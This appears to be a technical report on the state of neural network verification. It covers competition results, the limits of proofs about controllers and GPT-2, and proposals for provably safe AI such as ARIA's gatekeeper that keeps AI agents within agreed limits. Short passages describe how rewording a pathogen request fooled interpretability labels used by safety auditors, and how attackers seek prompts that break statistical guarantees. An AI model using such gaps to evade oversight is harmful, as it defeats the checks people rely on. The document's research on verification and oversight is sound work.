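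The software converts positions from −4 to 4 meters into numbers from 0 to 1 before passing them to the network, so Marabou has to check inputs from 0.09375 to 0.90625. Suppose an engineer later installs a sensor with a range of −5 to 5 meters and rescales its readings to the same 0 to 1. A car 3 meters from the center, at the edge of the road, would produce the input 0.8, which the network learned to treat as 2.4 meters. Marabou's proof would still be correct, but it would no longer show that the car stays on the road.

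Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a link between the two proofs the embedding gap. Their tool, Vehicle, automatically translates the inequality written in meters into Marabou's version. Doing the whole proof in a proof assistant would avoid the translation, but the largest network anyone has verified that way has a few hundred neurons.

The complete proof also assumes that the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 meters. Only measurements can support these assumptions, as with any proof about a physical system, including one based on the world models in proposals for provably safe AI.

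A small difference between models can reverse a result, as it does for the single pendulum in ARCH-COMP. The controller passes when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, but fails when immrax models the feedback as continuous. With continuous feedback, a pendulum that starts from the highest allowed angle and speed is still above the limit of 1 after half a second.

A system with one variable can behave the same way. Suppose x starts at 1, changes at rate u, and must be at most 0.6 after half a second. The controller sets u = −x.

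| Feedback | x after half a second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Updated every 0.05 seconds | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599 | passes |
| Updated every 0.025 seconds | 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.603 | fails |
| Continuous | e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 | fails |

Holding the action helps here because each action is based on a slightly older and larger value of x, so x falls faster. A control computer that updates twice as often would normally be an improvement, but here it would break the specification.

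The pendulum model also sets gravity to 1 and friction to zero. The gravity value could reflect a choice of units. If the lengths are in meters, one unit of time would be about 0.32 seconds on Earth, and the controller would have to update every 16 milliseconds rather than every 50. The lack of friction and delay is harder to justify. A real hinge has some friction, and a real controller needs time to read its sensors and compute an action, but the proofs assume the controller responds instantly at the start of each control step.

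## How fast is the reach of verification growing?

Some problems that took verifiers days to settle in 2017 now take seconds. This speedup is hard to convert into a growth rate because the competitions' problems, rules and entrants change from year to year. Benchmark proposers also choose many problems because they are difficult for current tools.

### Network size

The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 have about 13,000 parameters each. VGGNet-16, which entered VNN-COMP in 2022, has 138 million. That is a 10,000-fold increase in five years, or more than sixfold per year. VGGNet-16 was still the largest network in the 2026 edition, whereas growth at the earlier rate would have produced one with over 200 billion parameters.

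The rise before 2022 overstates the tools' progress, because some of the VGGNet-16 specifications vary only one pixel, while the ACAS Xu specifications cover wide ranges of every input. The flat line since then may understate their progress. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGGNet-16 properties in 2026, so that benchmark can't show whether the tool could have handled a network ten times as large.

### More tools and more benchmarks

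According to the organizers' yearly reports, 12 teams took part in 2021, 11 in 2022, seven in 2023 and eight in 2024. Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, but one withdrew during the evaluation. In 2026 there were 13 tools from 11 teams, including all seven from the year before.

Several of the six newcomers mainly reimplement known methods. Vanderbilt University's n2v is a Python successor to its older tool NNV, but so far it is weaker, with 632 proofs in the regular track compared with NNV's 1,028. Bright, from the University of Kent, applies published bound propagation techniques in a new software framework. So the number of tools has grown faster than the number of methods.

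The number of scored benchmarks rose from 12 in 2022 to 25 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. Most of the 2026 benchmarks were not new, but many had changed tracks. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 benchmarks were divided into 16 regular and nine extended ones. An overview table in the 2026 report still shows that division, although the 2026 results cover 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. If the table's labels date from 2025, seven benchmarks moved up to the regular track, including VGGNet-16 and the vision transformers. The winner's shares of regular-track instances in 2025 and 2026 would then be based on different sets of problems.

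The competition has also begun to cover new kinds of property. Until 2026, its specification format could not describe a property that involves two networks, or one network applied to two inputs. Benchmark proposers sometimes worked around the format's limits by changing the network. For the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, because the format couldn't relate inputs to outputs directly.

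The new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, removes many of these limits, and four benchmarks in the 2026 extended track exist only in that format. One of them appears to use pairs of ACAS Xu networks, judging by its name ("isomorphic") and the format's new features. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances in that benchmark, proving 46 of them, and PyRAT proved 40. Parameter counts don't capture this extension of what the tools can prove.

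### ACAS Xu over nine years

ACAS Xu provides the clearest long-term comparison because its networks and ten original properties have stayed the same. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Reluplex took an average of 11 minutes per network for property 3. In 2026, the time limit was 116 seconds per instance, and three tools settled all 186 instances, including property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. PyRAT proved the first 45 instances on the list in a little over a minute in total.

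Better algorithms and faster hardware both contributed, and the competition doesn't separate them. PyRAT, for example, ran on a machine with a GPU.

Nine of the 13 tools in 2026 settled at least 95% of the ACAS Xu instances. The benchmark can therefore still expose a weak or faulty tool, but it can no longer show how much the best tools improve.

### How the choice of problems affects solve rates

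The benchmarks that still leave room for improvement are harder to interpret. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet entered the competition in 2022 and are still in it. But the current CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps only two of the four original networks, so its solve rate isn't directly comparable with its 2022 rate.

The proposers also removed every image that plain CROWN, a method from 2018, could handle, which greatly widens the measured gap between CROWN and α,β-CROWN. On the filtered benchmark, CROWN proves 0% of the properties with no known counterexample, and α,β-CROWN proves 76%. Going by the 2022 figures for the medium-sized CIFAR-100 network before filtering, CROWN alone proves robustness for about 70% of the images that any verifier could, and α,β-CROWN's 2026 success rate on the rest would raise that to over 90%.

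Filtering makes sense in a competition, since an image that every tool can handle doesn't help rank them. But filtering makes the older method look useless and the newer one less reliable than it is on ordinary images.

Filtering can also hide progress if proposers keep replacing solved problems with harder ones. Of the 60 instances that Konstantin Kaulen chose for the 2026 benchmark on certified training, α,β-CROWN had already timed out on 18, so it could be expected to settle at most about 70% of the benchmark. If the organizers keep these 60 instances, later editions can show progress on them.

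A similar concern led to ReluSplitter, the program that makes networks harder to verify without changing their outputs. Its developers argue that many existing instances don't distinguish modern verifiers because they are either too easy or too hard.

VNN-COMP invites benchmark proposals based on important real-world problems, but the participating teams add another layer of selection by voting on which ones enter the regular track. A team has little reason to vote for a benchmark that its tool can't load, so the vote could keep out the largest networks and the least common designs. The 2026 regular track still included at least one hard benchmark, the binarized traffic-sign networks, on which only three tools scored any points.

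Tool developers also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 in the regular track, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers. A team may choose problems that suit its own methods. However, Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI coding assistant, earned 646 points on those seven benchmarks to α,β-CROWN's 644, so any advantage from proposing them did not decide the order of the top two.

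### Tuning, hardware and rules

Teams submit their own settings for each benchmark, so an improvement from one year to the next may come from better settings rather than a better method. The organizers partly limit this by requiring benchmark proposers to supply a program that generates instances from a random seed. In 2025, teams also had to fix their settings before the final test sets became public. But a team can still tune its tool to networks that have been in the competition for years.

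In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested several verifiers on 79 networks as an ordinary user would, without having each developer adapt a tool to the problems. No verifier was best on all of them, and the tools had complementary strengths, so a user could settle more problems by running several than by running any one.

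NeuralSAT, whose developers say they use the same settings for every benchmark, gives a rough idea of what a tool can do without tuning. In 2026 it settled 2,637 regular-track instances (78%), nearly as many as PyRAT's 2,679, but it also gave 94 incorrect results. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. Tuning alone can't be assumed to explain the difference between NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, because they also use different methods.

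The organizers offered the same three types of machine in 2025 and 2026, but teams could switch between them. PyRAT ran without a GPU in 2025 and with one in 2026, so any gain in its results reflects the switch as well as changes to the program.

The scoring has changed too. Until 2024, fast tools earned a time bonus, which the organizers dropped in 2025. In 2026 they tightened the rules for counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future editions include less tuning and a set of scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year, which the current series was not built to do.

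### A baseline made from older methods

SuperSimple helps avoid some of these problems because it applies older methods to the 2026 instances. Kaulen deliberately made the verifier minimal. It uses a standard attack, CROWN from 2018 and the optimized slopes from 2020, without splitting.

SuperSimple settled 1,551 of the 3,373 regular-track instances (46%), but 823 of those came from the safeNLP sentence classifiers. Without safeNLP, its share falls to 32%, while α,β-CROWN's falls only from 94% to 91%.

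| Benchmark | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | Counterexamples: α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| Distribution shift (distorted digits) | 53 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| ReluSplitter | 28 | 96 | 24 | 24 |
| Power grids | 17 | 62 | 0 | 6 |
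| YOLO (object detection) | 8 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 | 35 | 38 |

The two tools differ mainly in how many properties they can prove. Across the regular track, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A simple attack is enough to disprove most false properties, but proving most of the true ones in the competition takes more than a single set of bounds.

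The comparison gives a rough estimate of what methods such as branch and bound and cutting planes have added since 2020. It probably overstates their contribution, because α,β-CROWN had a GPU and SuperSimple did not, and because the proposers removed the images that CROWN could handle, which largely explains the zeros for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

Kaulen also wanted to find benchmarks that have become too easy. The malware benchmark is one, since SuperSimple settled all but one of its 150 instances. On the CORA benchmark, SuperSimple settled 147 instances, and the best tools settled only five more. Another 28 remained undecided for every tool, so CORA still has hard instances, but it barely distinguishes the state of the art from six-year-old methods.

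### The closed-loop competition

The closed-loop category of ARCH-COMP grew from three tools and five benchmarks in 2019 to four tools and 12 benchmarks in 2026. The benchmarks have not changed since 2024. They can still show whether tools have become faster or more precise, but not whether tools can now handle larger controllers or longer horizons than those benchmarks include.

The small number of entrants also makes the series fragile. Sasaki and colleagues list NNV, Verisig, VenMAS and ReachNN among the tools that took part in earlier editions, but none of the four took part in 2026. When a tool drops out, its best results disappear from the tables, even though the method still exists.

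The set of solved instances hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, and the main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum with the less robust controller from about 40 minutes to 14. Its developers had reorganized the software libraries that compute Taylor models, partly because updates to the Julia programming language had slowed the old code considerably. Some of the speedup may therefore be a return to earlier performance.

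A threefold speedup also adds little to what a tool can prove if the tool uses it only to split boxes more finely. If the tool splits four dimensions equally, each side of a box becomes only 24% shorter, or 17% shorter with six dimensions.

Over a slightly longer period, results on the quadrotor suggest progress. In the 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues, POLAR-Express verified a 12-state quadrotor, but NNV, Verisig 2.0 and JuliaReach failed and CORA's result was unsound. In 2026, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the competition's quadrotor specification. The comparison is rough because the starting sets may have differed, but more than one tool can now handle a system of this kind.

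### Vibecheck

Vibecheck is a newcomer in VNN-COMP 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they told an AI system what they wanted and let it write the program. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak described the work in "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding", published in July 2026.

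Vibecheck came second in both tracks, scoring 574 points to α,β-CROWN's 600 in the extended track. The table shows results from the regular track, including those of two other leading tools and nnenum, an older verifier from the same university as Vibecheck.

| Tool | Place | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
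| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

More than half of the 65-point gap between the top two tools comes from the traffic-sign networks, where Vibecheck found 14 fewer counterexamples than the winner. Vibecheck's proof count was within 2% of the winner's and well above those of tools that academic groups had developed over several years.

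The lack of incorrect results matters because a program written this quickly could easily have bugs that make it unsound. The organizers can't detect every false proof, but two of the benchmarks were designed to catch them. Vibecheck settled all 100 of the logic puzzles correctly. On SoundnessBench, it gave 14 proofs and 39 counterexamples, and left the other seven instances undecided. These results make a common bug unlikely in the basic layers that the two benchmarks use, but they don't provide the same check on Vibecheck's 111 proofs for vision transformers.

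Bak is a general chair of the competition and helped propose three of its regular-track benchmarks (VGGNet-16, the image generators and the aircraft-taxiing controller). That gave him unusual knowledge of the event, but the scores show no clear advantage from it. Vibecheck tied with α,β-CROWN on two of the three and did worse on VGGNet-16, with 16 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 18.

Regardless of its ranking, Vibecheck appears to have been catching up with the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, rather than extending what verifiers can prove. Across the 30 benchmarks in the two tracks, it proved fewer properties than α,β-CROWN on nine and the same number on the other 21. Equal totals can include different instances, so Vibecheck may have proved some properties that α,β-CROWN did not. Its clearest leads were one extra counterexample on TinyImageNet and one on a new cruise-control benchmark, and it avoided the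 error that α,β-CROWN made on SoundnessBench.

The verifier mostly combines techniques that other verifiers already use, namely bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimized slopes. Wehbe and Bak describe one component, a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU, as "maybe new". The competition tested only the complete program, so its results don't show how much that solver contributed.

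The project was well suited to AI coding. The main methods are in published papers, and the code of α,β-CROWN is public. Most benchmarks were available from earlier years, so a developer could test each new version of the program on hundreds of problems and compare its answers with those of existing tools. In 2026 the organizers also released their evaluation platform, which lets a team rehearse the competition on its own server. Bak, who had created nnenum years earlier, could also recognize a promising approach or a suspicious result, and a team without that experience might not have done as well.

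So far, AI has greatly reduced the work needed to build a strong verifier, but Vibecheck's results show little sign that AI has made previously infeasible proofs possible. On the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 properties undecided and Vibecheck left 89. Vibecheck was a single project by two people over two months, so it doesn't show how far a longer effort, or one aimed at new algorithms, could get.

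The reduction in work could matter more for closed-loop verification, where only four tools took part in 2026 and none of their developers reported building a tool this way. Several of the four lack features that others have. For example, immrax can't handle controllers that hold each action between updates, and CORA needed a custom program for the VerticalCAS benchmark because it doesn't support systems that combine discrete time steps with several controllers. Adding such features is mostly programming, and developers could check the new code against the published tools' answers.

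## Can any of this be done for language models?

None of the benchmarks described in VNN-COMP 2026 involves verifying a model that generates text. The main obstacles are that the operations inside a transformer can loosen bounds much faster than ReLU layers do, and that there is no obvious way to describe a range of sentences with numbers. Size alone doesn't explain the lack of such benchmarks. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than the VGGNet-16 image classifier, for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties.

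A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GPT-2 small uses 768 numbers per token. In each layer, attention combines information from different tokens, and a small feedforward network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every possible next token.

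### Attention and softmax

For each token, attention computes a score a_j for every token j that it can draw on. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

s_j = e^(a_j) / (e^(a_1) + … + e^(a_n))

The output is the average of the tokens' values, which are further numbers computed from the embeddings, using these weights.

If three tokens have attention scores between −1 and 1 and all have a value of 10, the output is exactly 10, because the attention weights add up to 1. But a verifier that bounds each weight separately would only establish that each is between 0.063 and 0.787. Multiplying these bounds by 10 and adding them up over the three tokens gives an output between 1.9 and 23.6.

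*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to avoid this loss. If y is the average of the token values v_j with weights s_j, raising token j's score a_j changes y at the rate s_j(v_j − y). So y is largest when every token with a value above the average has its highest allowed score and every token with a value below it has its lowest. The maximum average isn't known in advance, but the verifier can sort the tokens by value and try each cutoff. For 1,000 tokens, it has to check about 1,000 candidates instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of high and low scores.

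This gives the tightest bound that any method can get from the score intervals alone. However, the intervals don't show how the scores depend on each other. If two tokens' scores vary between −1 and 1 but are always equal, both weights are always ½, yet the intervals allow a weight of 0.88. In a real transformer, the scores and values depend on each other because they come from the same tokens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested their method on image classifiers with attention and proved more properties than with earlier softmax bounds.

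### Normalization and depth

Most transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Both depend on the current input, and the division can greatly magnify small changes.

A token with only two numbers shows the extreme case. Layer normalization turns 3 and 5 into −1 and 1, and it turns 3.99 and 4.01 into almost exactly the same pair. If a verifier has only the bounds 3.9 and 4.1 for both numbers, either one could be the larger, so a range 0.2 wide for each input becomes a range about 2 wide for each output, from about −1 to 1.

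The effect is milder with hundreds of numbers per token, and the result has a limit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that no normalized number can exceed √(d − 1) in size, where d is the count of numbers per token. For GPT-2 small this limit is about 27.7, before the layer applies its learned scaling. Normalized numbers have a typical size of 1, so a verifier that has to fall back on this limit has very little information about the token.

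Batch normalization avoids the problem because its mean and standard deviation stay fixed after training. During verification it only multiplies by constants and adds constants, which bound propagation handles exactly. The α,β-CROWN team therefore used it in place of layer normalization in the competition's vision transformers. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team also reduced the number of layers and attention heads because transformers are hard to verify. The resulting models have two and three layers and correctly classify about 60% and 62% of their test images. α,β-CROWN still proved only 61.5% of the benchmark's properties.

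As in other networks, loose bounds compound with depth. If, for illustration, each layer made the bounds three times too wide, three layers would make them 27 times too wide, and the 12 layers of GPT-2 small about 530,000 times.

### What safeNLP proves

An image specification can give each pixel a range of brightness, but words don't vary continuously, so researchers usually define the allowed inputs as a region around the embeddings. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) developed the general procedure behind the safeNLP benchmark and reviewed earlier work on text classifiers. That work began with interval bounds, which were fast but too loose for deep networks. A later tool, DeepT, used zonotopes to verify that larger transformers keep their answer when an attacker replaces words with synonyms.

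In safeNLP, the verifier analyzes only a small classifier that works on the output of a language model. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other contains medical queries. The benchmark's proposers cite European legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. They built each specification in four steps:

1. Take a sentence from the class that the classifier should recognize, such as "Are you a robot?"
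2. Create variants by changing characters and words, and by having a language model called Vicuna rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert every variant into a single point with 30 coordinates, using embeddings from another language model, Sentence-BERT.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these points.

The verifier must then prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the correct class. The classifier has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters. Sentence-BERT is not part of the network being verified.

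The best tools settled every instance, and about 61% of the boxes contained a point that the classifier gets wrong. But each of these counterexamples is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that Sentence-BERT would convert into those numbers, so a counterexample doesn't show that anyone could fool the classifier with real text.

The proofs have a similar gap. They cover a new paraphrase only if Sentence-BERT places it inside the box, which they don't guarantee. The box could also contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning, in which case the proof would guarantee that the classifier gets that sentence wrong.

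The proposers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. A company could, for example, return a fixed, human-written disclosure whenever the filter recognizes a question about whether the chatbot is a robot. If the chatbot writes the answer instead, the proof doesn't cover that answer.

### Attempts on GPT-2

Some researchers have started to analyze language models directly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues apply polynomial zonotopes to GPT-2 small. Many of their results concern individual attention heads, the attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. The researchers let every number in every token's embedding change by up to ε, then try to prove that a head always gives the most weight to the same token.

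Earlier work had identified two heads in the first layer that respond to repeated words. The first behaved as expected in all 60 test sentences with a repeated name, and the second in 36. For ε = 0.0005, Zhang, Huang and colleagues proved that the first head's main target stays the same in all 60 sentences, but they could prove this for the second head in only one. At ε = 0.002, they could not prove it for either head in any sentence.

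The first-layer results are proofs, but the whole-model results are not proofs in the same sense. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation around the original input and adds a remainder to cover the error. Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate this remainder by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2. A search for counterexamples found none in 450 cases across GPT-2 and a smaller model. They also derive a remainder that is guaranteed to be large enough. On a four-layer test transformer, it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

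The allowed changes are also very small. An ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbor, so the set contains no text other than the original sentence. Someone who types text into the model therefore learns no more from a guarantee about the next token over this set than from running the model once. The guarantee can still help researchers compare how sensitive different internal mechanisms are.

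Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use sets that contain different sentences, built from the embeddings of each word's synonyms and the region between them. With five choices for each of 20 words, such a set would cover about 10¹⁴ sentences. However, they verify one layer at a time, and the property they verify concerns how well people can interpret the model rather than what it writes.

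Many interpretability researchers train a simpler stand-in for part of a layer. Only a few of the stand-in's units are active at a time, and each has a human-readable label. A safety auditor could use these labels to spot a dangerous request. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, a small change in wording switched the main labels for a request about growing a pathogen to labels about workplace culture. To measure such failures, Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound the difference between the stand-in's output and the output it is supposed to match.

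For one kind of stand-in at layer 1 of GPT-2, they proved that the difference is typically less than 1 for every number. This is moderate accuracy at best, since paraphrases cause changes of a similar size in the model itself. The differences grew in later layers, and attacks confirmed that loose bounds were not the only cause. Training the layer 6 stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest labels were guaranteed to remain among the strongest under every allowed change.

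GPT-2 itself accounts for some of this. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. For those sentences, the claim that synonyms don't affect the prediction is false, so even a better verifier couldn't prove it.

Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They build the input set for each layer from sampled sentences instead of carrying bounds through all the earlier layers, so an untested combination of synonyms could produce values outside the set. They propose giving each block of the model an input box and proving that the block's outputs always fall inside the next block's box. This would stop errors from accumulating across layers, much as a certificate function stops them from accumulating between control steps. The boxes are currently too small, by a factor of five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging a box makes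 the next block harder to verify, so developers may also have to retrain parts of the model.

Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team. *ZonoGPT* concerns an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes that a verifier uses to enclose a layer's possible values. The subtitle begins with "Towards", so the paper presents this as a step toward verifying such models.

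### Proofs based on explanations

Another approach uses an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a one-layer transformer that reads several numbers and returns the largest. The aim is to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs, a much broader guarantee than robustness around one example.

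The most direct proof is to run the network on every input. There are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, but about 10³⁶ lists of 20 such numbers. Suppose researchers discover that the network gives larger numbers higher attention scores and then copies the number with the most weight. Each score depends on only two tokens and their positions, so a program can check the 4,096 pairs of values for each pair of positions instead of every complete list. The program must then bound how much the smaller numbers could still affect the answer.

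Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network allowed shorter proofs. The proof also tests the explanation of how the network works, because a wrong or incomplete explanation gives a weak bound on accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and cites two later papers that use it, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

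The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. The leftover terms look like random noise, but a proof has to cover the case where they all push the answer in the wrong direction. If there are 100 leftover terms of size 0.01, their worst possible total is 1, while terms with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1. These worst-case totals compound as the number of layers grows. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case limits with estimates of typical behavior, but the result would no longer be a proof.

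Their network also has no feedforward layers or layer normalization. Its task, returning the largest number, has an exact definition, but nobody has a comparable one for harmful text.

### Guarantees from samples

NNV and its successor n2v also offer conformal prediction, a statistical method. It only has to run the network, so layer normalization and depth cause no special difficulty. NNV's developers report that conformal prediction can handle larger networks and inputs than their other methods, though with only probabilistic guarantees.

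In a simple version, the user draws 99 test inputs at random and scores each result, with higher scores being worse. The 95th-lowest score becomes the limit. A new input drawn from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its score has at least a 95% chance of being within the limit. In general, for m test inputs and an allowed failure rate α, the limit is the score in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. If every result within the limit satisfies the specification, a new input's result has at least the same chance of satisfying it.

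The method assumes nothing about the network, but it requires the test inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent random draws from one unchanging source meet this condition.

The 95% is an average over possible sets of test inputs. An unlucky set of 99 can produce a limit that is too low, and about one set in 40 produces a limit that covers less than 90% of new inputs. Lowering the allowed failure rate takes many more test inputs. A rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999, and at that rate a service that answered a billion prompts a day could still have about 1,000 daily failures.

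A proof over all allowed inputs rules out all of those failures, however rare. Sampling can easily miss them, as it would miss the counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench. VNN-COMP's published totals don't show how many of NNV's and n2v's "verified" answers, if any, came from conformal prediction.

Conformal prediction assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. This assumption is its weak point for a public chatbot. Attackers search for prompts that make the model fail and share the ones that work, so a 95% guarantee doesn't apply to those prompts.

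## Do the results support proposals for provably safe advanced AI?

The competition results give little reason to expect broad proofs about the weights of a frontier model, but most of the proposals don't require them. Most instead involve verifying an AI system's proposed actions, the code it writes, or a small controller that can take over from it. For these, finding a proof is often easier than describing the world and defining safety accurately enough for the proof to matter.

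### What the proposals would verify

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes machines that act only after checking a proof of safety. A DNA synthesizer would reject any order without one. A data center's chips would run only proof-carrying code, which is code that comes with a proof that it follows the chips' rules.

The scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding one may take a very capable AI, but a short program can check it. People have to trust only that program, not the AI, which cannot prove a false theorem however intelligent it is.

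Tegmark and Omohundro plan to verify ordinary code rather than large neural networks. They expect that the deployed programs "will generally not be neural networks", because language models look too messy inside for formal verification. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as code with proofs attached. Humans, with help from AI, would still write the specifications.

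*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups this plan and several similar ones under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Such a system has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The verifier can approve outputs one at a time, so the AI itself doesn't have to be interpretable.

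Their examples need very different world models. In one, an AI translates a program from C to Rust, and the verifier checks that both versions behave identically. The world model for this is little more than a list of allowed inputs and possible attacks. In another, an AI designs geoengineering measures that provably stabilize the climate without harming ecosystems, which requires a model of the climate.

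Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, a sound limit on the probability of failure is level 9, and strong guarantees need at least level 8. A sound VNN-COMP verifier therefore comes close to the top. The scale for specifications goes up to 7, and a level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want. The competition's specifications rank much lower, at about level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.

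VNN-COMP mostly doesn't use a world model, so its proofs cover a network's outputs but not the consequences of those outputs. ARCH-COMP provides a world model in the form of equations of motion. Dalrymple and colleagues rate hand-built models of this kind, which engineers use for aircraft and car controllers, at level 4 or 5 on a scale that goes up to 5. But level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law, and nobody has given such a proof for ARCH-COMP's frictionless pendulum.

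Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes how advanced AI would help build a "gatekeeper" that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

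The proposals thus involve several kinds of proof, and the competitions bear on only some of them:

| Subject of the proof | Example from the proposals | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A network's weights | The AI system itself meets a specification | VNN-COMP, with networks of up to 138 million parameters and mostly narrow properties |
| A proposed action | Approval of one DNA order or one drone flight | ARCH-COMP for simple physical systems, nothing for biology |
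| Code | A firewall without security holes | Benchmarks of AI-written verified code |
| A small controller | A backup that can take over from a car's main AI | ARCH-COMP, with up to 12 state variables |
| Hardware | A chip that rejects uncertified programs | Neither competition |

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA has since moved away from the physical systems to which the closed-loop competition's results are most relevant. In November 2025 it cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI for writing models and proofs. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were likely to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools that AI agents and people can use to write and check models, specifications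 and proofs.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had aimed to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface, but progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper cannot protect against a model that anyone can run without it.

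Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

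ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress and to politics, not to a failure of closed-loop verification. Ammann still lists controllers for medical devices and aircraft as possible later applications. But the programme's next results will mostly be about software, so they won't show whether a gatekeeper can handle a power grid.

Ammann also acknowledges that directly proving a neural network keeps a grid stable may be intractable, and recommends training a second network as a certificate. The VNN-COMP benchmarks for such certificates have at most six state variables, far fewer than a realistic model of a national grid would need.

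### Proofs about a frontier model's weights

The competition results are most discouraging for proposals to verify a frontier model directly. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable" for formal reasoning, even in a small model with a few billion parameters. VGGNet-16, the largest network in VNN-COMP, has less than a tenth as many parameters, and the proofs about it concern changes to individual photographs. The attempts to verify GPT-2 small covered only single layers or changes too small to alter a word.

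The closed-loop proofs cover only controllers with fewer than a thousand neurons. The organizers supplied the equations of motion, and almost every specification described a simple region to reach or avoid. When a frontier model operates a computer or talks to the public, there are no known equations for how its surroundings respond and no simple region that captures what is unsafe.

The competition results don't rule out larger proofs, since nobody has entered a frontier model and the time limits are short. But more computing time wouldn't produce a mathematical definition of "text that helps someone build a weapon".

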